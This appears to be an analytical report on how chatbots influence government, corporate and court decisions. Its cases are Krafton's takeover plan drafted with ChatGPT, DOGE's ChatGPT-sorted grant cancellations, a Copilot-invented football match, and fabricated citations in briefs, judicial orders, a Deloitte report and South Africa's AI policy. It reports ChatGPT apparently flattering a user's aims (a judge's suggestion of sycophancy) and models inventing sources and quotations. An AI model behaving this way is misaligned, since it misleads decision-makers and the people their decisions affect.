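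An AI system can also influence government decisions without holding an official position. ChatGPT has no such position in Bellingham, but its wording went into the requirements for the city's billing software. There is better public evidence that ChatGPT helped shape that tender than that Diella has shaped one in Albania, where it was supposed to do so as part of its official role.

A title can still give an AI system influence over time. A system with a seat receives the papers, its analysis has a regular place on the agenda, and it may become awkward to overrule. If Albania uses an AI system billed as incorruptible to work on tenders, a reviewer who rejects its recommendation may have to explain why, while one who approves it will probably face no questions. Most reviewers would then learn to approve, and the human check at each stage would become a formality.

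### Whether the office shields the people behind it

Many Albanians suspected from the start that Diella would be a scapegoat. On the day of the announcement, Tirana Times quoted a Facebook user who predicted that the stealing would continue "but now the blame will go to Diella".

Legally, the prediction looks wrong. The decrees make Rama responsible for the system, and the Constitutional Court stated that responsibility for anything done through AI stays with the body or official holding the legal power. Radio Nacional reports the court's view that technology cannot justify avoiding that responsibility. Bisha is likewise suing Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the company that helped to produce the avatar for €1 million over her likeness. The AKSHI investigation has also targeted people, but it is a weak test of the prediction because nobody claims that Diella handled the tenders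 in question, so the accused could hardly blame it.

Proof is a harder problem than legal responsibility. An official who rigs a tender himself may leave emails, drafts or, as in Bellingham, a chat log that records what he wanted. An official who approves a biased criterion that an AI system proposed can say, perhaps truthfully, that he trusted the system. The bias may come from a setting that a contractor adjusted months earlier, or there may be no person who caused it. Brojka warns that a system trained on past tenders with hidden corruption in them would keep favouring the same bidders and help to legitimise the result.

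Rama has since made one concession that would weaken such a shield. When he announced Gjoni, he said that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and that losing bidders would be able to check every page of it by hand. This should help them catch a bid that the system misread or a rule that it applied unevenly. It would help less if someone had designed a criterion to exclude them and the system applied it consistently. To find that, an auditor would also need to know who configured the system, what data they trained it on and which of its recommendations the human reviewers had changed.

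## Three decisions reconstructed by courts and inquiries

Courts and parliamentary committees can compel people to hand over emails and drafts and to testify about their decisions. Three cases from 2025 produced enough of this evidence to apply the counterfactual test in some detail. A chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid a payment, a US government official used it to sort research grants, and a British police force reported a football match that Microsoft Copilot had invented.

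### Krafton's $250 million earnout

In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised the sellers an earnout of up to $250 million more, based on the studio's revenue by the end of 2025. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to the cap. The contract left the studio's two founders and its manager, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including release dates. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as fraud.

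In spring 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing *Subnautica 2* in August would trigger an earnout of about $191.8 million. Krafton's analysis valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, the Delaware judgment on the dispute, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) writes that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

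Kim began to consider his options, including dismissing all three men. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that dismissing them with cause would probably not cancel the earnout and might lead to a lawsuit. (*How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* attributes the warning to Krafton's legal team, but the message quoted in the judgment is Park's.) Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also said the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around".

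At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what to do if there was no deal. The strategy it wrote was for Krafton to tell fans that it was protecting quality, lock down the studio's code and its publishing rights on Steam, the largest online shop for its PC games, and prepare materials for a legal defence. The strategy also included offering key staff reasons to stay and combining legal and financial pressure with softer incentives.

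Vice Chancellor Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It sent the founders a legal letter, took control of the Steam page, and posted a message on the studio's website falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the sequel. When talks stalled on 27 June, Krafton's head of strategy, Richard Yoon, wrote that it might be easier to "just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton dismissed all three men on 1 July.

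In March 2026 the court ruled that Krafton had broken the contract twice, by dismissing the men without cause and by taking operational control. Krafton had first said it dismissed them for planning to release the game too early. During the lawsuit it claimed instead that the founders had secretly semi-retired and that all three men had downloaded company data. The judge rejected both claims as pretexts. She reinstated Gill as the studio's chief executive, extended the earnout period by the 258 days he had been out, and left damages to a second phase of the case.

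### What ChatGPT contributed to the takeover

Kim wanted to avoid the earnout and was already considering dismissals before the first ChatGPT answer that the judgment mentions, so he did not get the aim from ChatGPT. The reversed version of the counterfactual test is usually hypothetical, but something close to it happened here when ChatGPT first gave him an unwelcome answer that agreed with Park's and he carried on anyway.

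Kim wrote to Park that ChatGPT "now" "starts to answer" that cancelling would be difficult. This could be loose wording, or it could mean that earlier answers had been more hopeful. He deleted that chat, and admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, so it's hard to rule out that the chatbot had encouraged him earlier.

ChatGPT contributed more to the means. According to the judgment, the idea for the task force came from ChatGPT. The match between the strategy and Krafton's other steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company in this position might well have taken some of them anyway. Companies in contract disputes often write legal letters. Yoon had also circulated a draft of an announcement to fans on 4 June, at about the time Kim was asking for the strategy.

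ChatGPT's advice could have mattered most in the Steam lockout, which stopped the studio from releasing the game and forced Gill to negotiate. The lockout was also central to the second breach, the seizure of control. The dismissals, which were the first breach, do not appear in the parts of the strategy that the judge quotes. Without ChatGPT, Krafton would probably still have tried to push the three men out, but perhaps more slowly, and the studio might have released its game first.

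It is less clear whether ChatGPT encouraged Kim. The quoted parts of the strategy contain no warning that locking the studio out could itself break the contract, although they recommend "external consultation". ChatGPT's first answer was that his aim would be difficult to achieve, but it helped him pursue it when he asked again. A lawyer in ChatGPT's place would have had a professional duty of independent judgment, and should at least have raised the risk of a breach before writing the plan.

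### Sorting humanities grants with a yes-or-no question

In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal agency that funds research in subjects such as history and philosophy, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholars' and writers' organisations sued. The federal court's decision, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), describes how officials chose the grants.

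President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". In response, staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) first rated each grant awarded under President Biden as having a high, medium, low or no connection to these subjects. They then passed a spreadsheet of the ratings to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit the president had created to cut spending. Neither man had worked in government before or had experience awarding grants.

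Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unconnected to these subjects. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit within 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

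ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient manuscripts, on the grounds that the manuscripts gave insight into Jewish thought. It also answered yes for studies of American women in Paris and of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

Judge McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to satisfy him, which would be sycophancy. The phrase "at all" in the question is a simpler explanation for many of the answers, since most humanities research has some connection to culture or identity. But it does not explain the plastics answer. There ChatGPT cited the industry's influence on city officials, which has nothing to do with DEI on any ordinary definition.

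Fox combined the staff's ratings with ChatGPT's answers in the final lists. He gave the lists to the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. In an email on 1 April, McDonald objected that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but he acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

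### How much ChatGPT's answers distinguished between grants

DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of those awarded under Biden, so it cancelled roughly 97%. ChatGPT's answers can't have had much effect on which grants survived. Unless it answered yes to almost every grant, officials must have cancelled some that got a no. The surviving grants were largely for archives such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein, which someone at DOGE could easily have picked out by name.

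ChatGPT's answers could still have mattered by making the list longer. If DOGE would otherwise have cancelled only the grants that NEH staff had flagged, the answers cost many other scholars their funding. But they changed very little if DOGE was going to cancel nearly everything anyway.

The evidence mostly favours the second possibility. On 12 March, the day the two men first met the NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants and noted that about $322 million could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald testified that the objective was to start with "a clean slate". Another NEH official, Adam Wolfson, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they were also targeting grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

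Fox had also begun sorting grants without a chatbot before the first meeting. He searched their descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and put some of the results in a category called "Craziest Grants". The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, points out that he did not search for comparable words such as "white" or "heterosexual".

ChatGPT's reasons also seem to have been unnecessary for explaining the cancellations to the scholars. One version of the termination letter cites the agency's changed priorities and the president's agenda, and gives no explanation specific to the grant. Fox put a reason from ChatGPT beside each grant in the lists he showed McDonald. This made the process look more like a review of individual projects than it was.

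McMahon counts ChatGPT's reasons among the methods DOGE used to select grants, and the selection of some grants may have depended on them. On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The case did not depend on the use of ChatGPT, because in 2025, before she knew DOGE had used it, she had already found the free-speech claim likely to succeed.

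The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*. The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported that it was not yet clear whether the government would appeal.

### The football match that Copilot invented

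On 6 November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its fans in the stadium. The city's Safety Advisory Group had recommended excluding them after hearing from West Midlands Police. In a report to the group, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023, but that match never took place.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the police's evidence for the government. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists the match as one of eight inaccuracies in the police report. Someone at the force told his inspectors that the match had come from a search using Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

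The dates make it very unlikely that the invented match caused the original ban. The police initially planned to let the fans attend, but changed their position after speaking to Dutch police on 1 October about disorder at Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam the year before. By 7 October they preferred a ban. The minutes of that day's meeting, quoted in the Home Affairs Committee's *Football Policing* (2026), record that they formed this preference "in the absence of intelligence", but officers told the committee that they had described the Dutch conversation at the meeting. The group confirmed its advice on 16 October. The invented match appeared in a written report for a further meeting on 24 October.

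That report could have affected whether the ban stayed in place, because the group's chair had said it would support "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". Even then, the match itself probably made little difference, because the sentence Cooke quotes does not allege any trouble there.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the police's key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. This matters much more than the invented match, because a review by other police experts called Amsterdam the "tipping point" in the decision. But the committee does not identify the claims or give the date of the query. Copilot could have helped to cause the ban if an employee made the query before 16 October, but would have helped only to defend it if the employee was collecting material for the written report.

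Cooke thinks the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. That is plausible for the inaccuracies the force had already written down in a letter of 10 October, but much less certain for material that first appeared two weeks later.

At least one of the other errors looks like a human mistake. The report claimed that 5,000 police officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch police told the inspectors that the real figure was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch account, a Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

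Most of the inaccuracies made the fans seem more dangerous than the evidence showed. Cooke concluded that the force had been influenced by confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. *Police missed 'global consequences' of Birmingham ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Carey, 2026) reports that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, went further, saying the force had sought only evidence that supported its preferred position. Confirmation bias would also help explain why nobody checked the West Ham match, which should have been easy to look up.

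The committee accepts that the police also had credible intelligence of high tension in Birmingham, including a call among some local people to "arm themselves". On the available evidence, the group would probably have recommended the ban on 16 October even if nobody at the force had used Copilot, although that conclusion could change if the Amsterdam query turns out to have come earlier.

On 6 January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force had not used AI and that the error came from a Google search. On 14 January he apologised to them for giving incorrect evidence, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

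In August the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating Guildford, who had left the post by then, along with three officers and a member of staff. The IOPC (2026) alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It stressed that the investigation might not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC's statement that the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban fits the group's later reconsideration better than its original decision.

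### Advice for a decision already wanted

ChatGPT planned a strategy for Kim and sorted applications for Fox, while Copilot gave the police a false fact. These uses need different checks. Someone at the force could have caught the invented match by looking at a fixture list. At the NEH, an expert could have read a sample of the applications and compared them with ChatGPT's answers. No similar check would have worked at Krafton, because the strategy was competent in that most of its steps could be carried out. Its main fault was that it served a bad aim, and someone would have had to challenge Kim about that.

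In all three cases, the people involved had a preferred outcome, and in the first two a colleague had already given them an inconvenient answer. Kim went to ChatGPT after Park's warning, and Fox used it on the grants that NEH staff had cleared. Similarly, the Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT to help exclude a bidder after the purchasing manager had insisted on a competition. The police case fits this pattern less well because it is unclear when the search took place, but the force did have to produce a fuller written argument for a ban it had already recommended.

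A chatbot is useful to someone in this position because it makes justifications easy to produce. Organisations often ask for written reasons partly because a bad decision is supposed to be harder to justify than a good one. An official who had to invent reasons for cancelling hundreds of grants without a chatbot might give up, or ask a colleague who would object. ChatGPT can write a short reason for each cancellation almost immediately, so a written reason is much weaker evidence that anyone has considered the grant.

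But the chatbots did not cause all of the bad reasoning. The crudeness of Fox's keyword search did not come from a language model. Krafton offered the court new pretexts after the old one failed, and the police appear to have confused Amsterdam with Paris on their own. People have always been able to find support for the answer they want, and the chatbots seem mainly to have saved them time and some arguments with colleagues.

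### Why court cases mostly show failures

These cases are a poor guide to how often chatbot advice leads to bad decisions, because good advice rarely causes a dispute. Suppose 1,000 chief executives ask a chatbot whether they can escape an earnout, and all of them get the answer that it would be difficult. 950 accept the answer and pay. The other 50 go ahead, and the sellers take five of them to court. Anyone who studied only the court records would find five executives who ignored the warning and might conclude that such warnings are useless, even though 95% of the executives heeded this one.

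Kim's first consultation shows how this happens. ChatGPT gave him good advice, consistent with Park's. If Kim had followed it, there would probably have been no lawsuit over the dismissals, and no reason for anyone outside Krafton to hear about the advice.

A chatbot's role in a decision can easily stay hidden even when the decision is disputed. Kim deleted the chat containing ChatGPT's answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, and the answer is known because he repeated it to Park on Slack. In the NEH case, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. The use of ChatGPT came to light after the judge ordered a fuller disclosure, which added about 3,700 documents. In Birmingham, the chief constable denied that his force had used AI, and someone else at the force contradicted him. In some other disputes, presumably nobody kept a copy or spoke up.

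Legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, also affects which advice becomes public. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* explains that Kim's exchanges with ChatGPT were not privileged because he had not obtained the advice through lawyers. If a lawyer had given him the same strategy, the court might never have seen it. Court records may therefore make chatbots look worse than human advisers simply because bad advice from chatbots is easier to obtain.

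Selection may also partly explain why the people in these cases so clearly wanted a particular outcome beforehand. Motive mattered in both the Krafton and NEH lawsuits, because the courts had to decide whether the stated reasons were pretexts and whether officials had targeted certain viewpoints. Opposing lawyers therefore had good reason to look for evidence of what Kim and Fox wanted, and they found it. An official with no prior view who rejects a good project because of a chatbot's answer is much less likely to end up in court, since the applicant would probably receive an ordinary rejection letter and have no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

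## Fabricated sources as traces of unchecked use

Changhan Kim's questions to ChatGPT became public because a court obtained his messages. But anyone who reads a finished document can discover an invented citation by looking for the source. If a legal brief cites a judgment that doesn't exist, neither the author nor anyone who approved the brief can have opened that judgment.

A real citation tells a reader much less. A lawyer may have studied the case for an hour or pasted it from a chatbot without looking, and the page would be identical. Invented citations therefore reveal only some of the unchecked use, but where one appears it is almost certain that nobody checked. (The football match that Copilot invented for West Midlands Police gave its origin away in a similar manner.)

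### How a model invents a reference

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks these errors, points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations always have the same format, which an AI system can easily fill in. Prediction alone doesn't check whether the resulting source exists, so a citation can combine a plausible author, journal and year and still be false.

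South Africa's draft AI policy cited a 2021 article by Fourie and Botha on trust and fairness in AI. The citation includes a journal, volume and page numbers, and nothing about it looks wrong. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reprints it among six disputed references.

Some tools search a collection of documents before they write, which should reduce the problem but does not remove it. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools of this kind produced false content at rates of 17% to 33%, though newer tools may do better.

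### The court database

*AI Hallucination Cases* is Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. To be included, a case must have a court finding or implication that a party relied on invented content, and an opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed. Most entries involve fake citations, and some record only a warning.

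The database held 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed it. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries are the relevant ones for professional use of chatbots. There were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October, plus one without a date.

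In 466 of the 587 lawyer entries, the database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Some of these lawyers may have admitted using AI without naming a product. In other cases, the court presumably inferred AI use from the fake citations. A few of those inferences could be wrong, since people also misremember cases and copy each other's mistakes.

The database almost certainly misses many more cases than it wrongly includes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons: many invented citations go unnoticed, judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online.

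### A brief that Claude wrote and corrected

In a Louisiana personal injury case, a lawyer used Claude to write a motion to exclude evidence. A law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it.

Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. On 18 May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, but he also granted part of the motion.

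The lawyer knew that Claude had already invented quotations in this document but still believed its corrections were accurate. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, the court questioned the lawyers' citations in 2023, and they responded by submitting copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In both cases, someone had pointed out a problem, and the lawyers went back to the chatbot that had caused it.

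The motion partly succeeded, so at least part of what the lawyer asked for was legally justified. Another lawyer would quite possibly have asked for the same thing without Claude, so the fake quotations are little evidence about the decision itself. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations "because they were right on the merits".

A lawyer can also rely on a language model without choosing to consult one. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer shown during an internet search. The report, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), says two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

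### Two orders that judges withdrew

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after their staff used AI tools. In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities case, in breach of the judge's policy. The judge explained in a letter to the courts' administrative office (Neals, 2025) that his chambers then published an early draft by mistake on 30 June, before the usual review. Defence lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July, so the faulty opinion stood for at least three weeks.

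The Mississippi order had more immediate consequences. On 20 July, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. In his letter, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case file. This draft also had not gone through review. The court replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for clarification.

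According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, errors in the two orders included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case and invented quotations attributed to defendants. Wingate maintains that the mistakes in his order did not affect its core legal reasoning or the judgment. That may be true, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. To apply the counterfactual test, we would need to know whether he had settled on the outcome before the clerk opened Perplexity, and he does not say in his letter.

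### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system that enforces the conditions of welfare payments. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. In August a journalist told the department that an academic had found references in it to works that did not exist, including two books supposedly by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Paoli (2025) reports in *Fortune* that the $290,000 report also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, and that Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. The department had demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.

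Deloitte's explanation, in a letter released by the Department of Finance, was that staff had used generative AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. If so, the fake books entered the report after Deloitte had finished its analysis and are not evidence of who wrote the findings.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Crawford had published blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books, according to correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. A chatbot told to complete a vague reference to a blog post could easily have added a publisher and page numbers. But the journalist mentioned no similar real work for an invented article attributed to Carolyn Adams, and Deloitte had good reason to describe its AI use as only formatting.

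According to the same letter, Deloitte had also used a system based on ChatGPT, with the department's permission, to help analyse the computer code under review. This was probably a more important use of AI than the one the invented books drew attention to, since a mistake in the analysis could have changed the findings without producing any false footnotes.

Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and said its findings and recommendations had not changed. In October its chief executive apologised, and Deloitte (2025) accepts that staff had not followed appropriate review processes. The journalist had also complained that the report cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to justify a principle of software design, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Correcting the title would not make the article support that principle.

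### South Africa's bibliography

South Africa published its draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. The news site News24 found that some of the draft's academic sources were fictitious. The communications department first maintained that this did not affect the policy's substance, according to African Insider (2026). On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, saying that the failure had compromised its integrity and credibility. ITWeb (2026) reports that the formal withdrawal followed in June, that as many as six references were invented, and that the department suspended two officials during its investigation.

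In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), the minister, Malatsi, confirms the fictitious sources and calls unverified AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation". TechnoMag went further in its headline, claiming that AI wrote the policy. The six false references could have appeared if a chatbot wrote most of the policy, or if an official wrote every paragraph and then asked a chatbot for supporting references. Investigators would need the earlier drafts to tell which happened.

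The references are better evidence about the people who approved the draft. It had passed through the department, the minister's office and the Cabinet, and apparently nobody had tried to open those six sources, or if anyone had, it did not stop publication. Most ministers probably don't check bibliographies, and Malatsi said that his office had given robust feedback on the substance but "didn't interrogate the bibliography" (iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026)).

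He concluded that relying on AI to develop documents is unethical only when it's not declared. This seems too lenient. A declaration might have prompted someone to check the references, but a policy openly developed with AI that cited six nonexistent articles would still have misled the public about the research behind it.

### Wrong advice with real citations

A chatbot can give bad advice without inventing anything. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly harm the client. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot whether to settle, and it recommends going to trial, citing three real cases that a higher court has since overruled. Confirming only that the cases exist would not reveal the problem. If she follows the advice without reading further, she has relied on the chatbot as blindly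 as the Louisiana lawyer did, with worse consequences for her client.

Many decisions also involve no citations. The strategy ChatGPT wrote for Kim and the tender requirements it wrote in Bellingham needed no precedents, so they could not have contained invented ones. The same is true of most advice to a minister about a bypass.

Better software could make the measure even less useful. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and the Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records. These should keep many fake cases out of court. But a lawyer could use such a tool to remove the invented cases from a brief and file the rest unread. The number of fake citations would then fall even though lawyers relied on chatbots as much as before.

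### What a rising count can mean

The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). This growth doesn't by itself mean that lawyers and litigants became more careless, as a hypothetical example shows.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 100,000 |
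| Share containing an invented citation | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of those that reach the database | 20% | 40% |
| New entries in the database | 20 | 200 |

Here the number of entries rises tenfold even though people have become twice as careful, because more of them use AI and courts catch more of the errors.

More use is very likely part of the explanation. According to the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found in a March 2026 working paper that people without lawyers had brought more cases in US federal courts since generative AI arrived, and that the parties in those cases were filing more documents.

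eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains much, and asks why researchers have not found a large number of cases from 2023 and 2024 if they have simply become better at looking. This is a fair reply to the idea that Charlotin's contributors have become better at finding decisions, but not to the idea that judges have become more alert. The database records decisions. If a judge overlooked a fake case in 2023, there is no decision about it for anyone to find now.

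Researchers cannot separate these explanations without knowing how many filings people prepared with AI each year, which nobody has counted. Without that count, they also cannot compare how careful different groups are. Self-represented people account for about 59% of the US entries, but they may also file a large share of all AI-assisted documents, so they could be more or less careless than lawyers.

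The thousands of court cases are also hard to compare with the handful of known government documents, because a brief has an opponent with a strong motive to check it. Opposing parties raised the errors in both of the withdrawn US orders. The Deloitte report and the South African policy had no such opponent, and it was an academic and journalists who noticed the problem. There could easily be other consulting reports with invented footnotes that nobody outside the client's office has read closely.

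Researchers could learn much more from a random sample of 1,000 briefs filed by lawyers each year if they looked up every citation. This would measure how often lawyers file invented citations, and how that rate changes, whether or not judges notice them. It would not show how many briefs without invented citations contained a chatbot's argument that the lawyer had never examined.

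## Surveys of doctors, lawyers, civil servants and executives

Surveys also include professionals who used chatbots without trouble, while court records and fake citations mostly reveal those whose use went wrong. Surveys published in 2026 reported that 81% of American doctors, 62% of Texas lawyers and just over 60% of US federal judges used AI. These figures cover everything from transcribing a conversation to choosing a treatment, and far fewer respondents report anything close to asking a chatbot what to decide.

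### American doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' association, surveyed 1,692 US doctors between 15 January and 2 February 2026, asking which of 17 uses of AI they "currently incorporate" into their practice. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81% use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

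In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of doctors who answered the question picked at least one use of AI. Another 9% were unsure which AI uses their practice offered, and the AMA included them in the 81% it labelled "any awareness or use". The two-thirds figure in the headline of the AMA's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* also combines the 48% who picked a use in 2024 with the 18% who were unsure. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so the fair comparison is a rise from 38% to 72%. That is still a large increase, although the AMA also lengthened its list of uses and began to count doctors who hadn't finished the questionnaire.

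The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes was second, at 30%. Only 17% used AI for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12%.

These answers don't separate chatbots from other software. A radiologist whose program marks suspicious spots on a scan could tick "assistive diagnosis" without having used a language model. A doctor who asks a chatbot for the standard treatment for high blood pressure in pregnancy gets a summary that is in effect a recommendation. The 39% may well include more doctors who get advice from a chatbot than the 17% does.

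The AMA says participation was voluntary but does not explain how it recruited the doctors, so it is hard to judge whether enthusiasts were more likely to take part.

### British general practitioners

*Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,004 British general practitioners (GPs). In it, 52% said they had purposefully used generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) in clinical practice. The GPs responded in January 2026 through Doctors.net.uk, a network for UK doctors, in return for a £7.50 shopping voucher.

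*General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure of 25% for the previous wave. The questionnaires for that wave and the 2026 one both asked whether GPs had *ever* used these tools for any aspect of clinical practice, so a GP who once used ChatGPT to write a letter counts the same as one who consults it about every patient.

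The researchers give each use as a share of the GPs who use generative AI. Among all respondents, 35% had used ChatGPT, and 27% had used a generative AI tool to write letters. About 14% had used one for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and about 14% had used one for treatment options. GPs could select both, so between about 14% and 28% had used a tool for at least one of these two purposes.

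In 2025, 7% of all respondents had used generative AI for differential diagnosis and 6% for treatment options. Among users, the share who had asked for a differential diagnosis rose only from 27% to 28%. The growth seems to have come mainly from more GPs using the tools, and less from existing users switching from letters to diagnosis.

Among chatbot users, 47% of locums, who fill in temporarily at other doctors' practices, had asked for a differential diagnosis, compared with 21% of GP partners. Locums may have fewer familiar colleagues to ask, which would make a chatbot more attractive. This is only a guess, since the comparison includes only 66 locums and the researchers could not adjust it for age.

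The sample probably over-represents GPs who are comfortable online, because all of them came from one website, Doctors.net.uk. The bias may be small, since a separate 2025 survey of members of the Royal College of General Practitioners, which Blease and colleagues cite, found that 28% used AI tools, close to the 25% in the Doctors.net.uk survey that year.

### Lawyers

Published figures for AI use among lawyers range from about 21% to 83%. The lowest is the American Bar Association's figure for the share of law firms using generative AI designed for legal work, as reported in LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025). The highest, from Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), is the share of individual lawyers using any AI at work. LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports that nearly 70% use generative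 AI, based on a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a company that sells software to law firms.

Some of this range reflects real growth between the surveys, but a lot of it comes from differences in what they counted. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that, among firms with at least 500 lawyers, all 40 that gave details used legal AI tools. A firm of that size can truthfully say yes if one department has a subscription, so this result could be true even if most of the firms' lawyers never open the tools.

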